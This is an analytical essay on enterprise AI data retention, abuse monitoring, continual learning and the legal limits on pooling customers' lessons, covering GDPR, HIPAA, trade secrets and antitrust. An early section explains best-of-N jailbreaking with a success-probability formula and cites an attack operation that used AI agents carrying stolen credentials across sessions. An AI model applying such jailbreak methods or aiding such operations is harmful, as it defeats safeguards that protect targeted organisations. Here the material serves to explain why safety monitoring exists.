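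Customers would also need to trust that the software sends out only what it should. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but says verification is the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes two technical aids. Confidential computing processes data in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation gives an outside party cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because a customer that has checked one version of the monitor has to decide whether to trust the next.

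### Arguments for and against keeping the records

The safety argument rests on attacks that look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

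1 − (1 − q)^N

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only illustrative. But a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that 300 of them are versions of the same request.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests can look exactly like an employee's until someone compares them with the account's usual traffic. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report where an operation targeting roughly 50 organisations used an AI agent that gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI accepts the general point, and its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation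 and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

These examples make a good case for keeping some record for some time, but they don't establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for a "meaningful period" without showing that it had to be 30 days, and that the company has not disclosed the length of the rolling window in EFS. An attacker could spread the work over a longer period than the window covers. The examples also don't show that the provider has to hold the record, and by September both companies were building systems in which it doesn't.

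Anthropic says customers generally understood the value of monitoring. They objected mainly to having another company store their data and to having outsiders review it. A regulated firm that lets one more company store its data has to notify its clients, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some firms must also follow rules on who may read legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug safety reports. Their own staff, unlike Anthropic's reviewers, have the training and clearance to review a flagged conversation.

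The customer-held designs meet both objections but give the customer more expense and work. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data, and its security team has to deal with the alerts. Gogia thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank can handle that work, but a small firm without a security team might be safer if Anthropic did the reviewing. Help Net Security notes that the customers who advised on the design were a self-selected group of large buyers.

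The episode also bears on Patel's prediction that providers will withhold their best models from customers who refuse to let them train. Anthropic did require a concession about data for access to its best models, though for safety and not for training, and within 12 weeks it offered large customers a way to avoid that concession. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites a CNBC report that businesses provide most of the company's revenue. OpenAI was also promising to keep ZDR. A demand for training rights would probably meet at least as much resistance while customers can switch to a rival.

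### Learning before deletion

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits how long text is stored, but it doesn't by itself limit what software may learn while the text is in memory. For now this makes little difference, because released models don't change during use. But if a model capable of continual learning adjusted its weights during bank A's session, a workaround it learned there would remain in the weights even after the servers deleted every prompt and reply on schedule.

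Such an update might not break the ZDR promise as Anthropic words it, because the promise covers stored prompts and responses, not changed weights. That reasoning would fail if the weights had memorised the bank's records closely enough to reproduce them. Anthropic already keeps classifier results derived from ZDR traffic. A simpler program could do much the same as the update without changing the weights, by writing a two-sentence note about the fault before the session's text was deleted. The no-training clause would still forbid the weight update, and the confidentiality clause would probably forbid the note. But if bank A had agreed to both the update and the note, ZDR alone would not prevent the lesson from reaching bank B.

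Lessons extracted this way would be harder to check. SkillClaw's comparison of successful and failed sessions is impossible once the sessions are gone. An engineer with the transcript could trace a false lesson, like the one about Python's standard library, to its source, but without it would have to test the lesson from scratch. Bank A's workaround would be easy enough to test by exporting 10,001 rows from the same package and counting them. A lesson that depended on how bank A had configured its systems would be much harder to confirm.

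## What privacy law allows to be carried from one customer to another

Bank A waives only its own protection when it opts in to training. Privacy law still protects the account holders whose details appear in the agent's session, whatever the bank and the provider agree.

The main European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The fact that an accounting package drops rows above 10,000 doesn't relate to any person, so the GDPR doesn't stop bank A from publishing it. But the GDPR does restrict the earlier step of reading the session to find that fact.

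### Acting for the customer or for oneself

The GDPR assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. Bank A is the controller of its account holders' data, and the provider that runs its agent is normally its processor. The provider may use the data only on the bank's documented instructions and must delete or return it when the service ends. It relies on the bank's legal ground for reading the payments, so it doesn't need its own.

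The first bank's legal basis for processing personal data covers its own reconciliation work. If the provider also uses the session to improve bank B's agent, it is processing the data for its own purpose, and the GDPR treats it as a controller. The provider must then tell people how it uses their data, answer their requests and have its own legal basis for the processing.

Bank A also needs authority to release the data. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not later use it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on factors such as how close the new use is to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. Bank A collected payment data to run accounts. Using that data to make its own agent more accurate is arguably close to that purpose, but using it to improve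 a competitor's agent is much harder to defend.

The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and most don't fit the provider's situation. The provider would need consent from everyone whose data is in the session, including people who once received a payment from an account holder and have never dealt with bank A. It has no contract with any of them, and no law obliges it to train on their payments. In practice it would have to rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a controller use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

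### Whether legitimate interest covers training

In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave its view of legitimate interest as a legal ground for processing personal data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies a three-step test: there must be a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it.

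A provider could probably show a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, precisely stated and real. The board's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users.

The necessity test is harder to meet. The board considers personal data unnecessary if a model that doesn't process any could achieve the same purpose. Bank A's workaround is a poor case for the provider, because an engineer could learn it from an employee's two-sentence report or by exporting 10,001 invented rows. In general, the easier it is to separate a lesson from the people in the record, the weaker the argument for using their data to learn it. A provider could reasonably answer that nobody knows which lessons a session contains until someone has searched it. The board leaves such questions to regulators to decide case by case.

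The balance of interests depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. A customer of bank A would hardly expect an AI company she has never dealt with to train on her payment data for bank B's benefit. The board also lists financial data among the types of data whose use may seriously affect people. The provider can strengthen its case by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. People keep a right to object.

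The opinion guides regulators and doesn't bind courts. It also leaves out two matters important for pooling: when a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and how to treat "special categories" such as health data, which the GDPR bans organisations from using unless an exception applies. The board does cite a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on such data. Under that ruling, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. An agent's session log is very likely to be such a set.

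### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an article on legitimate interest for AI to the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states explicitly opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It was still missing from the compromise text that Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described in June.

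On October 21 the member states agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored the article as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a final text. *Ranking* (noyb, 2026), from the privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy rules. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as a proposal on November 17. The part of the Omnibus that did take effect, in July, postponed deadlines in the EU's separate AI Act. As of early December 2026,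 a provider that wants to pool customers' data has to comply with the GDPR without the proposed changes.

Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on legitimate interest. He reads the article as settling that they may do so while keeping the balancing test, so a provider would still have to show that it needed bank A's payment data and that account holders' interests didn't outweigh its own. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply. On that reading, the provider would have its legal ground without much argument. Under either reading, a processor must still follow its customer's instructions, so bank A would still have to release the data.

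The member states' position also affects pseudonymised data, in which direct identifiers are replaced with codes that could still be linked back to people. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states refused. According to Cornelißen, however, they added an article under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify anyone in it. It would become personal data again if that party passed it to someone who can.

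This would help pooling less than it seems to. The relief doesn't extend to processors, and a provider is a processor while it works for bank A. Bank B is also well placed to identify people, since the same person may hold accounts at both banks. A payment of an unusual amount on a known date could be enough to identify someone.

The proposed exception is narrow for health data. A paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU limits it to "incidental and residual" processing, where the developer did not set out to use sensitive data. Developers that find such data would have to delete it or, if they can't, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A provider that took in a hospital's sessions would know they contained patients' histories, so it could hardly call that processing incidental.

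### Health records and bank records in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Health records come under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which applies to hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities". A company that handles patients' information for a covered entity is its "business associate". A model provider becomes a business associate when a hospital's agent sends it patient records, and the hospital and provider must then sign a business associate agreement.

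The provider may use the records only as the agreement permits or the law requires. The agreement generally can't permit anything the hospital itself isn't allowed to do, with two exceptions. It may let the provider, as a business associate, use the records for its own management and administration, and it may let the provider offer "data aggregation", which means combining the records of several covered entities for analyses that relate to those entities' own operations.

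The law permits a form of pooling called data aggregation, under a rule written long before anyone had language models in mind. If 20 hospitals' agreements allowed it, a provider could compare all their rejected insurance claims and tell each hospital what had gone wrong. Training a general model on those claims would stretch the term "data aggregation", because customers outside the group would benefit too.

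HIPAA's privacy rules don't cover de-identified data, so anyone may reuse it for any purpose. An organisation can de-identify data in two ways. It can have an expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small, or it can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more precise than a year. If it removes the identifiers, it must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient. A business associate may de-identify a hospital's records for its own use only if its agreement with the hospital allows that, but one clause is enough and nobody has to ask the patients. Under the GDPR, the same company would have to justify its use of the identifiable records until they became anonymous.

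HIPAA doesn't require zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, Anthropic's API keeps records for the standard period when it is set up for HIPAA. The same document states that one API organisation can't combine the HIPAA setup with zero data retention, so a hospital that needs the HIPAA setup for its applications and zero data retention for Claude Code has to maintain two organisations. Anthropic's agreement doesn't cover services bought through another company's cloud.

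The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's privacy rules for banks protect people who use financial services for personal or household purposes, so payments between companies are mostly outside them. Unlike the rules for hospitals, they have no list of 18 identifiers and no expert procedure. They don't cover information that doesn't identify a consumer. One example in the rules is "blind data" without names, addresses or account numbers. A US bank could therefore meet the legal standard with less cleaning than a hospital. But a service provider that receives customers' identifiable data to do a job for the bank may use it only for that job.

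### Why weights are a legal problem

A regulator can't read a weight update to see whether it mentions anyone, as they could with a record or a note. If the updated model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model too, and sending the model to bank B's agent may mean sending part of bank A's records.

According to the EDPB, a model's weights are not always anonymous just because they are numbers. It considers a model anonymous if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely either that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or that a query could produce the data, even by accident. The developer has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model may therefore count as anonymous if only a few employees can reach it, but not if it is public. A model designed to supply personal data from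 its training can never count as anonymous, so one that a hospital had trained to recall its patients' histories would not qualify.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The board suggests documents showing how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person), and how well the model resisted attacks. It warns that passing a test against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks.

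Such attacks are a practical concern. The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) reported that Stanford and Yale researchers had found large portions of text stored in GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Developers usually try to reduce memorisation by removing repeated passages, since a model is more likely to memorise text it has seen many times. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, show why this isn't enough. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to add it to a model's training data. Alongside each chosen passage, they added altered versions. After training, they measured how well an attacker could tell which passages had been included, using only the probabilities the model gave to each passage.

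They compared the altered versions with exact copies. If *n* altered versions have the same effect on the attacker's success as *E* exact copies, each altered version is worth

ρ = E / n

exact copies. When the researchers replaced 10 of the 100 tokens at random, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65, so two altered versions did more than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it was still between 0.13 and 0.19. Adding a random token after every 20 left it at 0.83 in the model they tested. They found similar effects when they measured how much of a passage they could get the model to reproduce.

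Near-copies are also common. In a public training set whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more versions that differed by about a tenth, and over 20,000 that differed by up to half.

An agent's session records are probably worse in this respect than the web. A hospital agent may restate the same patient's history in every letter, form and referral. If it does so 40 times with a tenth of the words changed, and if the effects add up, a model trained on those sessions would be about as likely to memorise the history as if it had seen 24 exact copies. A filter that looks for exact repeats would remove none of the 40 versions. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes three colleagues who ask a chatbot for help with an email, some slides and some talking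 points about one confidential project. She notes that contracts that bar training avoid the problem entirely. A customer that lifts the ban to share lessons faces the risk again.

Shilov and colleagues tested four models with roughly one to three billion weights, which is small by current standards. In those models, shared words mattered most and shared meaning added little. But Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more and more like exact duplicates. Rewording a patient's history is therefore likely to protect the patient less in a large model than in the ones Shilov and colleagues tested.

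### Removing what a model has learned

The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for instance when they successfully object to a use based on legitimate interest. A provider can delete a session record or a line in a skill file in seconds. But ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the right to object as largely theoretical for model weights, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution after training.

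Retraining the model without the data certainly works, but it takes far too much computation to repeat for every request. Developers can reduce the computation by training separate parts on separate data and retraining only the affected part, if they planned for this from the start. "Unlearning" methods need less computation and adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text. Researchers have several times recovered text that such methods had supposedly removed, by storing the weights at lower precision or by training the model briefly on related material. Text that a model seems to have forgotten during training can also resurface later without further training on that text. Filtering the model's outputs is the easiest fix, but it leaves the data in the weights, and the EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

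US regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by making companies delete the whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, settled a case with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the resulting models. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. Both cases were settlements over specialised products, so they are weak evidence of what a court would do with a general model that thousands of businesses use.

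In February 2024, FTC staff also warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts training AI on people's data and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC acted on the same principle in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. A January 2024 staff post warned companies that sell access to models that if they break a promise not to train on customers' data, they could lose the models they built with it. Staff posts aren't binding and a later commission can abandon them, but the damages caps in the providers' contracts wouldn't limit this penalty.

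Pooling makes that penalty more serious. If a provider trains a separate model for bank A on data it had no right to use, and a regulator orders the model deleted, only bank A loses its model. If the provider trains a shared model on that data, the order could affect every customer. Bank B may also have duties of its own, since the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys a model containing personal data to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't process it unlawfully. A provider could avoid much of this by making the model truly anonymous after training, because the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should then not affect the model's later use.

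### A patient's history and an insurer's form

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital asks an insurer to approve a drug for a transplant patient. The insurer rejects the request twice. The agent then lists the patient's earlier, failed treatment in box 12 of the form instead of in an attached letter, and the insurer approves the drug. The agent has learned the patient's medical history and a better way to fill in the form.

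The patient's history is health data under the GDPR and protected health information under HIPAA, so it may not go to another hospital's agent just because it would be useful there. The advice about box 12 concerns an insurer's paperwork, so neither law restricts it and another hospital could use it immediately.

The agent learned the advice and the patient's details from the same few pages, so someone has to write a note that contains only the advice. A first attempt might read: "For a 34-year-old who had a liver transplant in March and reacted badly to the first drug, enter that drug in box 12." The note doesn't name the patient, but people at the hospital, and perhaps in the patient's town, would know who it was. HIPAA's list of identifiers would also require removing the month of the transplant.

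A second version of the note might read, "For transplant patients who reacted badly to a first drug, enter that drug in box 12." This is much safer, though at a small hospital it might still describe one person. The shortest version, "Enter failed treatments in box 12", identifies nobody but may be wrong. The insurer may want failed treatments listed only for transplant drugs, or only when the patient had a bad reaction, so an agent that followed the short note for every patient could lead to new rejections by the insurer.

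The details that make a patient recognisable may also be the ones another agent needs to work out when the advice applies. Software that strips out names and dates can't identify which details matter. That requires comparing this request with others to the same insurer, both approved and rejected, so removing a patient's identifying details from the note means reading other patients' records.

The hospital is in the best position to make that comparison, because it already uses these records to get its treatments paid for. Its staff could check 50 earlier requests, find that the rule holds for all drugs, and release the short version. A hospital with only three such requests couldn't tell whether the rule holds. In the United States, it could let the provider compare its requests with those of other hospitals if all their agreements allowed data aggregation. A de-identification clause would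 then let the provider reuse the resulting advice elsewhere. In the EU, each hospital would need its own legal ground for letting the provider combine its patients' health data with other hospitals' data, even if the only result were a sentence about box 12.

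## Trade secrets, rivalry and competition law

Privacy law doesn't stop the hospital from telling other hospitals about box 12, or bank A from telling bank B about the 10,000-row limit, but both may keep quiet anyway. Knowledge that isn't about any person can still be worth money, and a firm that gives it away may get nothing back or strengthen a competitor.

### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

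Suppose bank A offered to sell its workaround to bank B. Bank B can't tell what the information is worth until bank A explains the fault, and after that it has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), a paper on why markets invest too little in research. He also observed that useful information often arises as a by-product of ordinary business, as the workaround did.

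A buyer can estimate the value of information from what similar information was worth in the past, but will then pay too much for some items and turn down others it needed. Patents help where the seller can keep rights over how others use an idea. Arrow doubted that any law could make information fully ownable, because using it productively reveals part of it and nobody can define one item precisely enough to separate it from similar ones. Copying information costs almost nothing, so the most efficient outcome would be for every bank to have the workaround free of charge. The usual objection, that nobody would then pay for research, has less force here because bank A's agent found the fault while doing work the bank needed anyway.

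On July 12, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay called "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes at length. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer, rather than the seller as in Arrow's paradox, risks giving knowledge away, because a company that has paid for a model must also reveal its know-how to make the model useful.

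He worries less about uploaded documents than about what he calls "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools agents use and, above all, the corrections people make. A loan officer who corrects an agent's credit reports 500 times gradually shows it how she judges borrowers, even if she could never have written her method down.

Nadella proposes a boundary within which each firm would keep its data, session records, private tests, memory and any model weights it had adapted, and use them to improve its own models. Nothing, including the by-product data from its use of AI, would cross the boundary without the firm's consent. He also wants firms to be free to train their own models on the outputs they pay for, and to switch providers without losing what they have learned. Under this plan, all of bank A's agents could learn the workaround, but bank B's would learn it only if bank A agreed.

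Microsoft would profit from the plan. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells this kind of private cloud environment and software for switching between models. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, similarly argued that, under a proposal Nadella had published in June, the more of this machinery a company builds on Microsoft's cloud, the more it depends on Microsoft, whichever model it uses. Nadella quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir. Palantir's business also depends on customers wanting to keep their know-how away from model providers. But Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nadella was also criticising companies it partly owns.

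The essay offers little evidence. PPC Land notes that Nadella cites no research measuring how much value leaks through exhaust and doesn't explain how a small company without engineers would build its own learning environment. He also writes as if providers already learn from business customers by default, but the standard contracts forbid this. His argument works better as a warning about what a provider could learn if those terms changed.

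### Whether a provider could replace its customers

Dinneen and Vagle describe a further risk, which they call "replacement through knowledge acquisition". Suppose a software company's engineers use a model to write their product. Their prompts, code and corrections show how the product works and what its users ask for. If the provider trained on that material, its next model could do more of the company's work, and the provider could then sell a competing product. The income would pay for better models, which would make the remaining customers more dependent on the provider. Many employees' sessions, read together, could also reveal more about a firm than any one employee knows.

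This requires the provider to get the information. A customer might share it willingly, for instance in return for a specialised model. Otherwise the provider would have to break its contract, exploit ambiguous wording or make permission to train a condition of access. Without continual learning, the provider would also have to keep the records until its next training run.

The information must then be enough for the provider to do the customer's job. Dinneen and Vagle concede that it may not be, because much of a trade is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state, and a provider might not be able to reconstruct it from prompts. Nadella's point about corrections suggests that some tacit knowledge does leak, but nobody has measured how much. A provider that perfectly copied bank A's credit judgement would still lack the bank's licence, deposits and relationships with borrowers, so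 software firms and law firms look more exposed than banks.

Finally, customers must have no alternative, but for now they can switch to a rival provider. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are another alternative, because a firm can run one on its own machines and send nothing to a provider. In July 2026, Nolan reported that open-weight models made up 29 per cent of the traffic through a gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts software. That figure covers only Vercel's customers and may not be typical of banks.

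Dinneen and Vagle's main example of a provider using its strength to change data terms was Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5. Anthropic relaxed that rule for large customers six days after they published. But one provider could still pull far ahead of the others.

US competition law would offer little help in that case. According to Dinneen and Vagle, federal law restrains a company from shutting out its rivals, but not from imposing harsh terms on its customers. The provider and the customer aren't competitors until the provider enters the customer's market, and a court would probably then welcome the added competition unless the provider was close to monopolising that market too. European law does treat exploiting customers as an offence. When the EU investigated Amazon for using sellers' private data to compete with them, Amazon promised to stop. But such cases take years, and the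 EU's Digital Markets Act, which made that promise a legal requirement for large platforms, doesn't list AI services among those it regulates. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a duty like the one on US telephone companies, which need a customer's consent before basing their own marketing on what they learn from carrying calls.

A software company that expects its provider to become a competitor will treat any lesson it shares with the provider as shared with a competitor. This affects pooling even if the provider never competes with it.

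### What trade-secret law protects

A firm might be more willing to share if the law punished misuse of what it shared. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. The owner doesn't have to register anything. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) adds that, unlike patent law, trade-secret law doesn't require a human inventor, so a discovery by bank A's agent could qualify. German law applies much the same tests, according to SZA's *In a Nutshell* (2026).

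**Reasonable measures.** In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim by Rebecca Trinidad, who said OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she had developed in ChatGPT. According to the court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, she hadn't alleged any measures to keep them secret, and she had given them to a company with no duty of confidentiality. Her ownership of the outputs under OpenAI's terms made no difference. Trinidad represented herself and used a consumer account, so the case is weak guidance for a bank with a negotiated contract.

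IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) treats it as an open question whether business contracts with AI providers protect trade secrets. These contracts resemble the non-disclosure agreements that courts have long accepted, but a contract alone probably won't be enough. A court would also look at which employees could use the model, what the firm let them enter and whether it had trained them. Staff who use personal accounts for work are a particular risk, because they may accept terms that let the provider train models on what they enter.

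This gives bank A a reason, unrelated to the workaround, to keep its no-training clause. Ropes & Gray lists a ban on training among the contract terms that reduce the risk of losing trade secret protection. If the bank lifted the ban to share one lesson, it would weaken its claim to have guarded everything else in those sessions.

**Value from secrecy.** Bank A's workaround is a poor trade secret. Anyone who owns the accounting package can find the fault with a simple test, and the law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. A library of skill files would be a stronger one. Ropes & Gray think courts are more likely to protect structured collections of prompts and workflows that a firm has built up by experiment and kept internal than one-off prompts. Skill files are also the easiest way to move lessons between deployments, so the firms with the best ones have the most reason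 to keep them secret.

AI may also reduce the amount of information that qualifies as a trade secret. If a model can reconstruct a firm's method from public sources, a court might decide that the method was readily ascertainable all along. In April 2026, IPWatchdog reported that there was no known court decision on this question.

The owner of a trade secret has to say exactly what the secret is. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a case that failed because the plaintiff had explained what its software did but not the methods behind it. The trial court compared this to reporting the theft of an apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. The owner may not have to be exact at the outset. *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA* (D’Amore, 2025) explains that a federal appeals court refused to require full identification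 before the two sides exchange evidence, and left the jury to decide whether the description was specific enough.

Bank A could identify its workaround in a sentence, but it would struggle to identify its general way of running a bank, which is spread over millions of prompts and corrections. Dinneen and Vagle think most of the value lies in that kind of material, which is largely ordinary knowledge that becomes useful in combination. The law can protect a combination of public facts, but only if the combination is valuable because it is secret.

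Even a well-defined secret is hard to trace inside a model, which makes its use hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the indirect evidence that has persuaded courts in older software cases. One defendant demonstrated self-driving technology ten weeks after a key employee had left the plaintiff, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it so fast. Another sold software with the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's. Speed proves little against an AI company that releases new abilities every few months, but shared mistakes might prove more. If a provider's next model repeated a peculiar error from bank A's internal procedures, the provider would struggle to explain that as independent discovery.

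A court can order a company to stop using a secret or to delete it. If the secret is in a shared model's weights, deleting it reliably may mean deleting the model, and Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a judge would do that over one customer's secret. They think a court-ordered royalty is more plausible. A royalty would compensate bank A, but its competitors would still have what the model learned.

### Lawyers' duties to their clients

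A law firm often can't choose to give up its secrets the way a bank can, because the information belongs to its clients. American professional rules generally forbid lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, and this covers far more than trade secrets. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer discuss a case as a hypothetical, provided listeners are unlikely to work out who the client is or what the situation is.

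That exception roughly defines what a law firm's agents could share. A note that a court's filing system rejects attachments above a certain size reveals nothing about any client. Another firm would find it much more useful to know that a particular opponent settles as soon as someone asks for its internal emails, but a note saying so would probably reveal a client's case to anyone who followed the opponent's lawsuits.

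Lawyers also have to protect attorney–client privilege, the right to keep a client's communications with a lawyer out of court. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a judge refused to extend it to about 31 documents recording a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude. IPWatchdog reports that two of the judge's reasons were that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others. A law firm under commercial terms is in a better position than Heppner, but opting in to training would recreate one of the facts that counted against him.

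### When rivals may not pool

Contract law and professional duties allow pooling if the right people consent, but competition law can forbid it even then, because an agreement between rivals may itself be the offence.

Bank A's agent might learn that small businesses will accept an interest rate half a percentage point higher if the bank answers them the same day. The lesson contains no one's name, and bank A might willingly trade it for similar lessons from its competitors. If the provider passed it to every bank's agent, all the banks could raise their rates together.

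The US government brought a case of roughly this kind against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected landlords' private records of applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. It used them both to train its models and as live inputs when the software recommended rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that the landlords had illegally agreed to share this information and to align their pricing through the software. ProPublica reported that, according to prosecutors, one landlord had raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

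The two sides settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued, according to the Charlotte television station WSOC-TV. Because there was no trial, the settlement doesn't establish that training on competitors' data is illegal in itself. It does show what the government was willing to accept. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main terms:

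| Use of other owners' non-public data | Rule for RealPage |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent for a particular building | Barred, with narrow exceptions |
| Training a model | Allowed if the data is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Training on rents | Allowed only for the model that predicts whether tenants will renew after a rent offer, under the same age rule |
| Learning local patterns | Three existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller; any other model must be nationwide |
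| Giving the data to another landlord | Barred even if aggregated, anonymised or old, apart from some earlier survey data |

RealPage also had to retrain any model that didn't comply. As an exception, the software may use data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area if a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building.

The Justice Department chose 12 months because that is the most common length of a lease, and only about 7 per cent of leases run longer. It stressed that such limits depend on the industry and the facts, so a bank couldn't assume that year-old lending data was safe to pool. A year's delay could make a lesson about a software fault useless, since the maker might have fixed the fault by then.

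Anonymity matters much less in competition law than in privacy law. Competitors can still use a landlord's rent to set their own after the landlord's name is removed. The settlement also restricts training on data less than showing it to competitors, although privacy regulators worry about model weights because nobody can read them. A landlord can learn little about the building across the street from a national model that an old rent has slightly shifted.

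The workaround would probably cause no trouble under rules like these, because a fault that drops rows from an export is a technical problem with software. The settlement bars RealPage from leading discussions of pricing strategy, or of market trends based on private data, at meetings of its customers, but expressly lets it discuss how its products work and technical problems with the software.

### What each firm gains by withholding

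If the law allows two banks to share lessons, each must still decide whether sharing is worthwhile. Suppose each has one lesson it could contribute to the provider's shared model. A bank that contributes loses 4, the value of the lead it gives up over its rival. It also gains 3, because the provider tests the lesson and builds it into the model so that the bank's own agents apply it more reliably. The rival gains 3 as well. Each cell shows bank A's result first and bank B's second.

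| | Bank B contributes | Bank B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Bank A withholds | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both banks contribute, each gets 3 from its own lesson and 3 from the other's, minus the cost of 4, which leaves 2. But bank A does better by withholding, whatever bank B does. If bank B contributes, bank A gets 3 by withholding instead of 2, and if bank B withholds, bank A gets 0 instead of −1. Bank B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

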